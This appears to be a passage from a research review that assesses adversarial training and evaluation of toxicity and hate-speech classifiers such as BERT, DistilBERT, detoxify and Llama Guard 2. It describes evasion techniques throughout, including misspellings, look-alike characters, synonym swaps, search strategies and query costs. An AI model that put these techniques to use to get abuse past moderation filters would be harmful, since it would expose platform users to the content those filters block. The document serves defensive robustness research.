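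This is a fairly clean case of resistance to an attack family absent from the classifier's training data. Mou and colleagues altered the benign tweets too, so the system can't have succeeded by flagging every misspelling. But the test favoured the system, which is built to concentrate on one word per tweet, because the attack changed only one word per tweet. Most of the benign tweets were also unusually easy to recognise, since they came from a random sample from which the team had removed anything with hate keywords or negative sentiment. In addition, the letter and pronunciation representations came from 80,000 random tweets, which surely contained plenty of natural misspellings.

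### Twenty-five recipes and a rise in false alarms

Automatic attack recipes allow much larger training sets than hand-designed noise. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 recipes against three classifiers they had trained, two of which were DistilBERT models, smaller versions of BERT. Twenty of the recipes were variants of ToxicTrap, and the other five were older ones that alter characters, swap synonyms or do both. The attacks produced 936,742 altered texts that the classifiers labelled benign.

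Many of these were poor. In one, "incompetent idiots" running Seattle had become "capable geeks", the same problem as the slur that turned into "wolf". Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, then bad grammar, then unnatural text, and finally any text that two language models hadn't both classified as toxic, which left 264,672. People judged 94% of a sample from the filtered set to be toxic, compared with 89% of a sample taken before filtering.

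The naturalness filter may also have removed some realistic attacks. The people who labelled its training examples had to consider, among other things, whether the author seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning, which is what someone trying to evade a moderator does.

The team also attacked in the other direction, altering benign texts until a classifier called them toxic. Only 4,193 of these survived the filters. They then retrained DistilBERT and detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier, on several mixtures. For the mixtures in the table, F1 on ordinary Jigsaw comments changed by less than two percentage points. The results on altered texts, which the table gives, changed much more:

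| Classifier and added training data | Toxic texts missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, nothing added | 74.99% | 56.38% | 34.31% |
| DistilBERT, altered toxic texts | 14.58% | 75.05% | 55.19% |
| DistilBERT, altered toxic and benign texts | 12.66% | 65.52% | 60.91% |
| DistilBERT, equal amounts of both | 16.29% | 53.02% | 65.35% |
| detoxify, nothing added | 54.28% | 1.59% | 72.07% |
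| detoxify, altered toxic texts | 23.25% | 23.02% | 76.87% |
| detoxify, equal amounts of both | 22.92% | 3.97% | 86.55% |

The second row shows the result that Zhu and colleagues emphasise, a fall in misses from 75% to 14.58%. But the retrained DistilBERT also flagged 75.05% of the altered benign texts. It therefore classified 85.42% of the toxic texts and 24.95% of the benign ones correctly, an average of 55.19%, compared with 50% for a classifier that flags everything.

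The cause is probably the training mixture. It included nearly 200,000 altered texts, all labelled "toxic", so the model could learn to treat any altered text as toxic. Adding altered benign texts corrects this. The training set had only about 1,500 of them from Jigsaw comments, so for the balanced version the team repeated them until they matched the number of altered toxic texts. DistilBERT then missed 16.29% of the toxic texts, and its false alarm rate fell slightly below its starting level. This is better evidence of learning than the headline figure, because a general shift towards predicting "toxic" can't explain it. The false alarm rate of 53% is still very high, although these benign texts were selected in an attack for their ability to cause false alarms.

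The figures for detoxify after balanced retraining are much better, at 22.92% misses and 3.97% false alarms, but they are less reliable than they look because the two classifiers were probably tested on different texts. Detoxify's false alarm rates are all consistent with a test set of 126 texts, in which 3.97% is five texts, while DistilBERT's are consistent with a set of 1,575. The team made 126 altered benign texts from tweets and 1,575 from Jigsaw comments. In a separate experiment, the released version of detoxify flagged 2% of the 126 tweets and 81% of the 1,575 Jigsaw texts.

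DistilBERT's 75% miss rate before retraining is also partly a result of how the texts were selected. The recipes had searched for texts that fooled DistilBERT models trained on the same comments, so another DistilBERT was bound to do badly on them. This explains why its balanced accuracy was 34%, well below chance. Detoxify, which wasn't one of the targets, missed 54% before retraining. Some of DistilBERT's improvement may have come from retraining making it less like the targeted models.

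Zhu and colleagues describe the result as robustness against unseen attacks. The test texts were new, but they were produced by the same 25 recipes as the training texts, so they are held-out examples, the weakest of the five meanings of "unseen". The dataset records which recipe and which kind of alteration produced each text, so it would have been easy to leave one kind, such as synonym swaps, out of training and then test on it.

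Filtering the training texts made little difference to robustness. When trained on the same number of unfiltered texts, DistilBERT missed 16.55% instead of 14.58%, and detoxify did slightly better than with filtered ones. Wrong labels like the one on the "capable geeks" sentence therefore seem to do limited harm when about nine in ten texts are labeled correctly.

### Retraining compared with switching off attention heads

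Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared three defences against the same attack. The attack uses the classifier's internals to shift the vectors of word fragments in the direction that raises the error, then replaces fragments with real ones near the shifted positions. They ran it against the undefended classifiers. The first defence, augmentation, added attacked texts to the training data, one for every three ordinary texts. The second, gradient-based training, shifted the vectors during training and needed no attacked texts. The third, which required no retraining, switched off the two attention heads that seemed to contribute most to the attack's success.

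Judging by the scores, they did not attack the defended classifiers afresh. The attack on BERT had produced 5,026 successful texts from Jigsaw, and a tenth of that is 503. The defended models' accuracies of 66.00%, 42.74% and 65.81% correspond to 332, 215 and 331 correct answers out of 503. The scores for the other three classifiers also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on a tenth of their attacked texts. So this was a static test, and for augmentation it used held-out examples from a single attack recipe.

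| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads switched off | 66.00% | 73.14% | 29.10% | 29.78% |
| Gradient-based training | 42.74% | 69.01% | 34.96% | 38.67% |
| Augmentation | 65.81% | 59.09% | 45.31% | 58.89% |

All four undefended classifiers scored close to zero. Switching off attention heads was the best defense on Jigsaw, though only by a single text for BERT, and the worst on ToxiGen, where augmentation was best by a wide margin. Furniturewala and Zubiaga explain the reversal by arguing that a Jigsaw classifier relies mostly on one head, so removing that head removes the weakness, while a ToxiGen classifier relies on many heads and has to learn from examples.

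A simpler explanation is the general shift towards "benign" discussed earlier. Most of the attacked Jigsaw texts were benign, so this shift would correct their classifications. In another experiment, the two researchers varied the share of toxic texts among the attacked ones. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy gained on Jigsaw by switching off heads fell from 66.5 to 7.3 percentage points for BERT and from 87.1 to 9.9 for RoBERTa.

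Suppose that switching off the heads corrects a share $a$ of the attacked toxic texts and a share $b$ of the attacked benign ones. With a share $t$ of toxic texts, the overall gain is

$$g(t) = ta + (1-t)b$$

For BERT on Jigsaw, $g(0.1) = 66.5$ and $g(0.9) = 7.3$, which gives $a \approx 0$ and $b \approx 74$. For RoBERTa, $a$ is again about 0 and $b$ is about 97. The defence corrected most of the benign comments and almost none of the toxic ones, so it would barely hinder someone trying to get abuse past a Jigsaw classifier. On ToxiGen, the same calculation gives an $a$ of about 13 for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa, so the defence did recover some hateful texts there.

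The loss of accuracy on unaltered text also depends on the share of toxic comments. Switching off the two RoBERTa heads lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on ordinary Jigsaw data, where toxic comments are rare, but by 37 points when 90% of the comments were toxic. Augmentation lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.9% to 88.7% even on the ordinary data.

Gradient-based training is the most interesting of the three for unseen attacks, because the model never trained on the attacked texts. On ToxiGen it raised accuracy from near zero to 35% and 39%, and the results stayed fairly stable during training, but on Jigsaw they were unstable. RoBERTa classified 69.0% of the attacked Jigsaw texts correctly after one pass through the training data and 12.4% after two. BERT fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between its third and fourth passes. The table shows the best pass for each model, which a developer could pick only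 with examples of the attack.

The experiment also lacks a control, which would be a second network with ordinary training. The attack tailored its texts to one trained network, so a different network might classify many of them correctly just because it is different. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of RoBERTa's 69% after a single pass came from the gradient-based training.

### Training on one alteration and testing on another

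In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) altered Jigsaw comments in nine ways, trained a separate BERT classifier on each kind of alteration, and tested every classifier on all nine, which the earlier studies had not done. Seven of the alterations change the spelling of words, for instance by inserting symbols ("i@di+ot"), masking letters ("i*iot") or abbreviating phrases. The other two put extra text before the comment, either random harmless words or a short introduction in which the writer poses as an expert, such as "I am a scientist".

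Half the texts of each kind are toxic, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and random guessing would score about 50%. The benign texts have the same alterations as the toxic ones. Each row in the table is a classifier, each column is a test, and the numbers are percentages.

| Trained on | Symbols | Repeats | Swaps | Missing letters | Look-alikes | Masks | Abbreviations | Expert introduction | Random words |
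|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | **81** | 74 | 61 | 62 | 72 | 78 | 69 | 50 | 50 |
| Repeated letters | 50 | **84** | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Swapped letters | 52 | 51 | **86** | 80 | 53 | 63 | 73 | 50 | 50 |
| Missing letters | 80 | 60 | 81 | **85** | 72 | 80 | 72 | 50 | 50 |
| Look-alikes | 54 | 68 | 64 | 67 | **81** | 57 | 61 | 51 | 50 |
| Masked letters | 74 | 76 | 73 | 71 | 74 | **84** | 71 | 50 | 50 |
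| Abbreviations | 58 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 69 | 73 | **80** | 50 | 51 |
| Expert introduction | 51 | 54 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 54 | **93** | 90 |
| Random words | 51 | 58 | 56 | 62 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 92 | **91** |

The classifiers averaged 85.0% on the alteration they had trained on and 61.8% on the other eight. Chance was 50%, so their margin above chance was about two thirds smaller on the other eight.

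Training on altered spelling did not protect classifiers against added text. Every classifier trained this way scored 50% or 51% when the attacker put harmless text in front of the comment. But training on either kind of added text protected almost as well against the other, even though one is a fluent sentence and the other a random list. These results would be expected if robustness transfers only between attacks that exploit the same weakness.

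Training on one type of misspelling helped unevenly with others, and often more in one direction than the other. A classifier trained on missing letters scored 80% on inserted symbols, but one trained on inserted symbols scored 62% on missing letters. Perhaps a model can easily learn to skip symbols, while missing letters require it to infer the word from what remains, which is a more general skill. Training on repeated letters did not help with other alterations. When Kang and colleagues inserted symbols into "you are dumb", the classifiers trained on repeats, swaps, look-alikes and both kinds of added text all missed it.

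The experiment may exaggerate the failures. The classifiers were trained only on altered texts that had fooled an existing detector, whereas a real moderation model would also be trained on ordinary comments. Several of the accuracy scores are exactly 50.00%, which on a balanced test set suggests that the classifier gave every text the same label. Such a classifier might still score toxic texts slightly higher than benign ones, but accuracy would not show this because all the scores would be on the same side of the threshold.

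The original version of detoxify, an ordinary detector with no special training against these alterations, averaged 62.8% on the nine altered test sets, compared with 89.5% on the same comments before alteration. The specialised classifiers did no better on unfamiliar alterations, averaging 61.8%. The comparison isn't strictly fair, because detoxify had far more ordinary training data, possibly including some of these comments. But it suggests that a few thousand examples of one alteration are a poor substitute for general training.

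An older experiment found more transfer. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, attacked RoBERTa on three tasks, one of them toxic comment classification, with ten kinds of misspelling, including shuffled letters, missing vowels, inserted symbols and look-alike characters. They measured AUC as a percentage of its value on unaltered text. Training on the attack used in the test raised this percentage by 12 points on average. Training on all the other attacks raised it by 9, and training on a single different attack raised it by 7.

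These gains carried over much better than those in the later study. One reason is probably that they were measured by AUC, which depends on how well a classifier ranks texts and not on where its threshold is set. Some of the attacks were also milder, since a third of the training texts had only 20% of their words altered and so resembled ordinary comments. Retraining also improved RoBERTa's results on unaltered toxic comments, so some of the apparent transfer may just be the benefit of further training.

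The averages combine very different results. When Eger and Benz trained on all the attacks except look-alike letters, the score on comments heavily disguised with such letters still rose by 29 points. The same procedure did not help overall against a very mild attack that cuts off the last letter of a word. In part-of-speech tagging, one of the other tasks, training on shuffled letters made the model up to 8 points worse against inserted symbols. This is an example on real data of the trade-off between attacks that Tramèr and Boneh proved for their artificial data.

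*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) studied spam filters, which perform a different task but use the same kind of classifier. It compared a BERT model trained only on inserted characters with one trained on the full range of attacks. The first model was at most 2.3 percentage points behind on five other attacks of the same class as character insertion, but 4.0 points behind on a reordering attack and 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters. The paper calls this "class-bounded" generalisation.

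The classes don't match the results for toxicity, however. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, training on inserted symbols helped more against look-alikes (72%) than against missing or swapped letters (62% and 61%). Their look-alikes include simple ones such as a zero for an "o", which may be easier for BERT than foreign letters. Whether an attack changes characters, words or something else is therefore only a rough guide to what will transfer, and the details of the alteration and the tokenizer also matter.

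All of these cross-tests used English. Lee and colleagues studied Korean, but they used the same disguises for training and testing, so their study doesn't show whether a classifier resists disguises it wasn't trained on.

### Training on several alterations at once or in turn

If robustness transfers poorly, developers can train on every alteration they know. Kang and colleagues trained a single BERT on all nine kinds, and it averaged 86.4%, slightly more than the nine specialists averaged on their own alterations. It beat the specialist on eight of the nine. The results showed no sign of a trade-off between attacks, though the joint model had nine times as much training data as each specialist.

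In practice, new ways of altering text appear one after another. When the team trained BERT on the nine kinds in sequence, using only the newest at each step, the final model averaged 65.6%. It scored 92% on the two kinds of added text, which came last, but only 54% on inserted symbols, which came first. A specialist had reached 81% on inserted symbols. Omar and Mohaisen (2022) similarly argue in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* that the benefits of adversarial training fade when developers later update a hate speech classifier with new data.

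Keeping some of the old examples largely prevents this. Kang and colleagues stored some texts with each earlier alteration and penalised the model when its internal representation of those texts drifted during later training. With this method, the final average was 83.3%, and accuracy on text with inserted symbols was 83%.

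## Automatic attacks rerun against the retrained model

A static test uses a fixed set of texts, but an attacker can rerun the same attack program against the retrained classifier to search for alterations that the new model gets wrong.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga altered ToxiGen statements to fool BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, then gave the same texts to Llama Guard 2. Between 8% and 15% of all the texts fooled it, and 31–42% of the toxic ones. When they ran the attack on Llama Guard 2 itself, it succeeded 80.5% of the time. Testing Llama Guard 2 only on texts altered to fool the other classifiers would therefore have made it look much more robust than it was. Nobody had retrained it against this attack, so the result doesn't show how well adversarial training works.

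### What an adaptive test requires

Static tests are especially likely to overstate the robustness of retrained classifiers. If a classifier misses "id iot" and its developers add that spelling to the training data, it will probably catch "id iot" in a static test but may still miss "i diot" or "idi ot". A program that tries every position for the space would find the spellings it still misses, and an attacker needs only one that works.

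Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain the problem with a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker looks for it deliberately. Their guidance is mainly about image classifiers, though most of it applies to text:

1. Specify what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can't rely on keeping it secret.
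2. Attack the whole defended system and tailor the attack to it. Researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so an attack may fail on a new one just because its settings are wrong.
3. Include attacks that differ from those in training. A model can overfit to its training attack, so testing with that attack probably overstates its robustness. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little.
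4. Check that the search has run for long enough. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't raise the success rate, and an attacker who may change the input without limit should eventually succeed every time.
5. Report accuracy on unaltered inputs as well.

They also recommend combining attacks text by text. Let $s_a(x_i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on text $x_i$ and 0 if it fails. The success rate of an attacker who can try every attack in a set $A$ on each of $n$ texts is

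$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A} s_a(x_i)$$

If one attack succeeds on 8 of 100 texts and another succeeds on 6 different ones, at least one attack succeeds on 14% of the texts. Someone who looked only at each attack's own success rate would put the worst case at 8%.

Even researchers who try to follow such advice often fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each must be tailored to its defence. Chat model defences that stop a fixed list of attacks also often fail once attackers adapt to them.

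Tests of toxicity classifiers are usually less demanding. Researchers rerun an existing attack recipe without redesigning it around the defence. The test is still adaptive, because the recipe responds to the retrained model's scores.

### How ToxicTrap works

The most detailed rerun test of a toxicity classifier is the one by Bespalov and colleagues. In their opening example, ToxicTrap changes "The village idiot" to "The village douche", and the toxicity score falls from 92.83% to 0.066%. A retrained classifier gives the altered phrase 86.84%. As outlined earlier, the program starts from a toxic text that the classifier catches, ranks the words by their effect on the benign score and alters them in that order. Some details matter for the results:

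1. *Goal.* The tweet classifier has three labels (hateful, offensive and benign), and turning "hateful" into "offensive" doesn't count as a success. One of the Jigsaw classifiers gives a separate score for each type of toxicity, so there the benign score has to rise above 0.5 and every other score has to fall below 0.5.
2. *Word ranking.* One version measures a word's effect by replacing it with an unknown-word marker, another by deleting it.
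3. *Permitted changes.* For each word, the program can insert or delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, substitute a look-alike character, or use one of the 20 nearest words in a set of word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together.
4. *Limits.* The altered text must score at least 0.84 on a measure of similarity to the original, and at most 10% of the words may change.
5. *Greedy search.* The program keeps a change if it brings the classifier closer to "benign", then moves on to the next word without reconsidering earlier choices.

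The 10% limit can't be strict, because replacing one word of "The village idiot" changes a third of the phrase. The program may round the limit up to a whole word.

### Results on tweets

The tweet classifier, a BERT model trained on the Davidson data, caught 96.62% of the 2,042 toxic test tweets before retraining, which left about 1,970 to attack. Bespalov and colleagues retrained it on altered tweets from either one version of ToxicTrap or five older attack recipes, and reran ToxicTrap after each retraining.

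| Added training texts | Word ranking in the test | Attack success | Queries per attempt | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deletion | 71.46% | 48.2 | 19.4% |
| None | Unknown-word marker | 72.23% | 48.0 | 19.4% |
| ToxicTrap, deletion ranking | Deletion | 21.97% | 69.7 | 28.8% |
| ToxicTrap, unknown-word ranking | Unclear | 11.17% | 74.7 | 33.1% |
| Five other recipes | Deletion | 8.28% | 75.7 | 27.9% |
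| Five other recipes | Unknown-word marker | 6.08% | 77.9 | 33.2% |

One ranking is unclear because Bespalov and colleagues list the 11.17% result under the unknown-word ranking in one table and under deletion in another.

These drops are large, and memorising a fixed set of altered tweets can't fully explain them, because ToxicTrap could find new ones. For the classifier trained on five recipes, the worst case is higher than 6.08%. An attacker who tries both word rankings on every tweet would succeed on 8.28% to 14.36% of them, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlap.

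Training on five other recipes protected the classifier better than training on ToxicTrap itself (8.28% against 21.97% when both tests ranked words by deletion). The variety of recipes may have helped, but the five recipes also supplied more altered texts. Separating these explanations would require training on equal numbers of altered texts from one recipe and from five.

If the program can always change at least one word, the rise in the average share of words changed to 33% suggests that the remaining successful attacks are mostly on very short tweets. This would fit the earlier prediction that a classifier that has learned to use context should improve more on long texts than on short ones. Bespalov and colleagues don't break the results down by length, so the prediction remains untested.

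### The cost on ordinary tweets

Training on a single recipe didn't harm performance on unaltered tweets, but training on five did:

| Added training texts | AUC | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| ToxicTrap, deletion ranking | 0.936 | 0.740 | 0.719 |
| ToxicTrap, unknown-word ranking | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| Five other recipes | 0.932 | 0.685 | 0.641 |

Each figure is an equally weighted average over the three labels. The fall in recall from 0.710 to 0.641 means the recalls for hateful, offensive and benign tweets fell by about 21 percentage points in total. If the whole loss was on benign tweets, the false alarm rate rose by the same amount. If it was on hateful tweets, the classifier either missed more of them or labeled more of them merely offensive. The averages can't show which happened.

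The retrained classifier may have raised more false alarms. Its AUC barely changed, so it still ranked tweets almost as well as before and had mainly moved the boundaries between labels. All the added texts had toxic labels, which would tend to make the classifier label more texts toxic, as happened when Zhu and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on altered toxic texts alone. Such a shift would also lower ToxicTrap's success rate.

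Some of the added texts probably had the wrong label too, as in the "wolf" example. PWWS, one of the five recipes, changed "More queer lady Templars" to "More curious lady Templars".

The single-recipe results are harder to explain by a general shift, since average recall and F1 rose slightly. But they are limited because the test used much the same attack as the training. None of the experiments measured false alarms on benign tweets with similar typos and synonyms.

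### Results on Jigsaw comments

On Jigsaw comments, ToxicTrap attacks still succeeded most of the time, even against classifiers trained on them. Bespalov and colleagues tested two DistilBERT classifiers, one with a single toxic label and one with separate labels for insults, threats and other types of toxicity.

| | One toxic label | Several toxic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before retraining | 99.27% | 98.75% |
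| Attack success after retraining | 60.28% | 71.70% |
| Queries per attempt | 48 → 104 | 49 → 91 |
| Words changed | 6.8% → 13.0% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| F1 on unaltered comments | 0.823 → 0.823 | 0.587 → 0.594 |
| Recall on unaltered comments | 0.794 → 0.811 | 0.515 → 0.535 |

The false alarm rate can be estimated for the classifier with one toxic label. Before retraining, it caught 59.76% of the toxic comments. Its average recall over toxic and benign comments was 0.794, so it must have flagged about 1% of the benign ones. After retraining, its average recall was 0.811 and its F1 was unchanged, which implies that it caught about 64% of the toxic comments and flagged about 1.5% of the benign ones.

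Retraining therefore raised the share of all toxic comments caught under attack from 0.4% to about 25%, with a small increase in false alarms. If everyone who wrote a toxic comment used this attack, the classifier would still miss about three quarters of those comments.

The difference from the tweets may come from the mix of training labels. About 83% of the training tweets are offensive or hateful, compared with 4.8% of the Jigsaw comments. A classifier with little evidence either way tends to predict the more common label. Hiding the insult may therefore be enough to fool the Jigsaw classifier, while fooling the tweet classifier also takes positive signs that the tweet is harmless. Length may matter too, because a 10% limit allows more changes in a long comment.

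Most platforms resemble Jigsaw more than the Davidson tweets, since toxic comments are usually a small minority. The 60–72% success rates are therefore probably more representative of real platforms than the 6%. Bespalov and colleagues report five-recipe training only for tweets, so it's unknown how much that training would have helped on Jigsaw.

### Was ToxicTrap really unseen?

Bespalov and colleagues call ToxicTrap an unseen attack for the classifier trained on five other recipes. They adapted those recipes from older, general-purpose attacks and gave each of them the same goal as ToxicTrap. The alterations also overlap:

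| Recipe | Letter changes | Synonyms | Word ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap, replace | None | Deletion |
| TextBugger | Insert, delete, swap, look-alikes | 5 nearest words | Deletion |
| TextFooler | None | 50 nearest words | Deletion |
| A2T | None | 20 nearest words, or suggestions from BERT | Gradient |
| PWWS | None | From the dictionary WordNet | Saliency |
| **ToxicTrap (the test)** | Insert, delete, swap, look-alikes | 20 nearest words | Unknown-word marker or deletion |

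Every alteration in ToxicTrap also occurs in the training recipes. TextFooler uses the same word vectors as ToxicTrap but considers 50 synonyms per word instead of 20, so the training covered a wider range of synonyms than the test. Three of the five recipes also rank words by the effect of deleting them, as one version of ToxicTrap does.

ToxicTrap is therefore a held-out recipe, but it closely resembles the attacks used in training. The result supports the view that robustness carries over to new searches through familiar alterations, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar alterations.

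The same five recipes would have allowed a stricter test, in which the classifier is trained on TextFooler, A2T and PWWS, which only replace words, and then attacked with DeepWordBug, which only changes letters. Bespalov and colleagues mention experiments in which they left one recipe out of training, but report no success rates for them. They also point out that a classifier trained without TextFooler still learns about similar synonyms from the other recipes.

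An attack that rewrites whole sentences would be further from the training data. Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata (2023), in *Playing the Part of the Sharp Bully*, used language models to generate implicit hate speech. According to Chai and colleagues, 90.7% of the generated messages fooled HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. Bespalov and colleagues built their tweet classifier on HateBERT but didn't test it on implicit hate.

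### Stronger searches and query budgets

Bespalov and colleagues compared greedy, beam and genetic search on the tweet classifier before retraining, but they report results for only two variants of greedy search against the retrained classifiers. Greedy search is fast but easily misses solutions. Beam search keeps several partly altered versions of the text at each step, so a poor early choice doesn't end the search. Genetic search keeps a larger collection of versions and combines them.

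| Search | Success before retraining | Queries per attempt | Success after training on five recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, deletion ranking | 71.46% | 48 | 8.28% |
| Greedy, unknown-word ranking | 72.23% | 48 | 6.08% |
| Greedy, weighted ranking | 74.71% | 179 | Not reported |
| Genetic | 80.49% | 1,026 | Not reported |
| Beam | 90.07% | 442 | Not reported |

Before retraining, greedy search with the unknown-word ranking failed on 27.77% of the tweets, and beam search failed on 9.93%. Beam search therefore succeeded on at least 64% of the tweets where this greedy search failed, so most of the greedy failures came from the search method rather than the classifier's robustness.

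The same could be true of many of the failures after retraining. Retraining may have made the word ranking less useful, much as training made the gradients useless in the digit classifier described earlier. Beam search took about 49 minutes on the undefended tweet classifier, so repeating it on the retrained one would have taken little time.

More queries don't always make an attack much more successful. When Bespalov and colleagues allowed only synonyms, attacks on the undefended tweet classifier succeeded 33.65% of the time with 5 candidates per word (22 queries on average), 66.70% with 20 (41 queries) and 69.99% with 50 (81 queries). These results are close to the curve of success against attack budget that Carlini and colleagues recommend, but there is no such curve for a retrained classifier.

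The published averages do allow a rough estimate of how much more expensive evasion became. If they include failed attempts, dividing the queries per attempt by the success rate gives the queries needed for one successful evasion, assuming that the attacker gives up on a text after each failure and tries another:

- On tweets, the cost rose from 67 queries to 1,281 after training on five recipes (with the unknown-word ranking).
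- On Jigsaw comments with one toxic label, it rose from 48 to 172 after training on ToxicTrap.

Whether this would deter an attacker depends on their access to the classifier. Someone with a copy can make thousands of queries for almost nothing. *HateBench* (2025) reports that most of the attacks it tested need more than 100 queries per text, and someone who has to post every version on a website would probably attract attention long before making that many attempts.

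ToxicTrap also needs the classifier's scores to rank words, and Kurita and colleagues argue that ordinary users usually see only whether something gets flagged. Some attacks need only these labels, but Carlini and colleagues note that they take many more queries. Attacking a local imitation of the classifier first would avoid most of these queries, though the altered texts may transfer poorly to the real classifier, as they did to Llama Guard 2.

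### White-box attacks on German classifiers

Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, studied attackers who can see inside the model. Their program ranks words by how much attention the classifier pays to them, then misspells them or uses a language model to replace words or insert new ones. They attacked two versions of a German BERT model, trained on the HASOC 2019 and GermEval 2021 datasets.

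Misspellings succeeded 73.1% of the time on HASOC and 93.5% on GermEval. The main word-level attack, which had stricter limits on changes in meaning, succeeded 4.0% of the time on HASOC and 49.8% on GermEval. The GermEval classifier was only 69% accurate to begin with, so its predictions may have been easy to change.

Khan and colleagues rejected ordinary adversarial training as too expensive and tried two alternatives:

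| Defence | Misspelling success, HASOC | Misspelling success, GermEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 93.5% |
| Third label, "abstain", for altered texts | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| Automatic spelling repair | 9.5% | 5.3% |

The abstaining classifier is trained on altered texts, but it learns to abstain on them instead of recognising hate. A classifier that abstained on every post, or flagged every post, would reduce attack success to zero. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining makes the system less useful. They don't report how often it abstains on ordinary posts or posts with innocent typos, which matters a great deal if a moderator has to read every post it abstains on.

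The repair system compares each word with the vocabulary of the training data and substitutes the most similar known word if the match is close enough. It needs only a list of common English misspellings for training, not altered hate speech, so it had not learned from the attack. But it can wrongly replace rare words that were spelled correctly. On HASOC, where many test words were missing from the vocabulary, the repair made texts less like the originals.

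Both defences target misspellings, and Khan and colleagues report only the misspelling attack against the defended models. Repairing the spelling would not change a correctly spelled synonym that is in the vocabulary. The abstaining classifier might fail on synonyms too, since its training examples of altered text were misspelled. Khan and colleagues could have tested both defences against the existing word-level attacks without writing a new program. They also don't say whether the misspelling program searched for new alterations against each defence or reused the old ones.

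### Four attacks on rumour detectors

In some experiments, adversarial training hardly helps. Chai and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers hardened in different ways, assuming the attacker knows the classifier's details. Their main results are for tweets containing rumours, so the task isn't toxicity detection, but the attacks are similar. The table gives average success rates over 20 repetitions.

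| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Adversarial training | A language model cleans the text first | Average score over rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter changes | 56.86% | 50.64% | 19.42% | 16.02% |
| Synonyms | 58.28% | 48.70% | 20.98% | 16.36% |
| Rephrasing by a language model | 43.60% | 39.67% | 19.80% | 23.34% |
| Several kinds combined | 74.95% | 63.41% | 34.54% | 31.91% |

Adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rates by only 4 to 12 percentage points. The last column shows results for a method proposed by Chai and colleagues, which has a language model rewrite the text several times and averages BERT's scores for all the versions. An unusual spelling or synonym is unlikely to survive every rewrite, so the method doesn't need examples of a particular attack.

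Defences that rewrite the input are easy to overrate if the rewrites vary from one query to the next. The scores then vary too, and a greedy search may keep changes that scored better only by chance. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models often defeat attacks that don't use gradients, and recommend that testers average over the randomness.

Chai and colleagues also tested a larger system that combines five classifiers, rephrasing and adversarial training. They trained it on the first three attacks in the table and held out the combined attack. The attack success rate was 10.59% on new texts altered by the training attacks and 13.16% on texts altered by the held-out one. The small gap is encouraging, but the combined attack probably overlaps with the training attacks, and every system was tested on the same fixed set of altered texts.

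The results for MRAT, a form of adversarial training that blends altered and ordinary texts, show why that last point matters. The combined attack succeeded against MRAT 72.95% of the time in the experiment on individually hardened classifiers, but only 15.38% of the time on the fixed set. The fixed-set experiment also strengthened MRAT with additions including five classifiers and random synonym swaps, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using a static test.

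### Repeated cycles of attack and retraining

On a real platform, attackers would respond to a retrained classifier, and its developers would retrain it again. The ToxicTrap experiment covers only one such cycle. For the five-recipe training, Bespalov and colleagues first trained the classifier on ordinary tweets, then ran all five recipes against that version and trained it further on the combined texts. They didn't generate new attacks as the classifier improved or add the ToxicTrap attacks that still succeeded to the training data.

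The system by Chai and colleagues alternates between training the classifiers and training the part that weighs their scores, but the altered texts stay the same throughout. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes a program that imitates human attacks and repeatedly generates new ones for training, but the paper tests the improved classifiers on a fixed set and leaves further rounds of human attacks to future work.

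*RedHerring Attack* (2025) includes a test of one complete cycle, on film reviews. The target was WDR, a program that detects whether someone has altered a text. The experiment retrained WDR on texts from the attack and then reran the attack on 500 new reviews:

| Classifier used with WDR | Score before attack | Score under attack | Score under a new attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 77.1 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
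| ALBERT | 55.5 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| T5 | 75.7 | 4.0 | 12.4 |

Retraining recovered between 8% and 17% of the loss. This is much worse than the results on tweets, though detecting alterations is a different task from detecting toxicity, and the attacks also differed.

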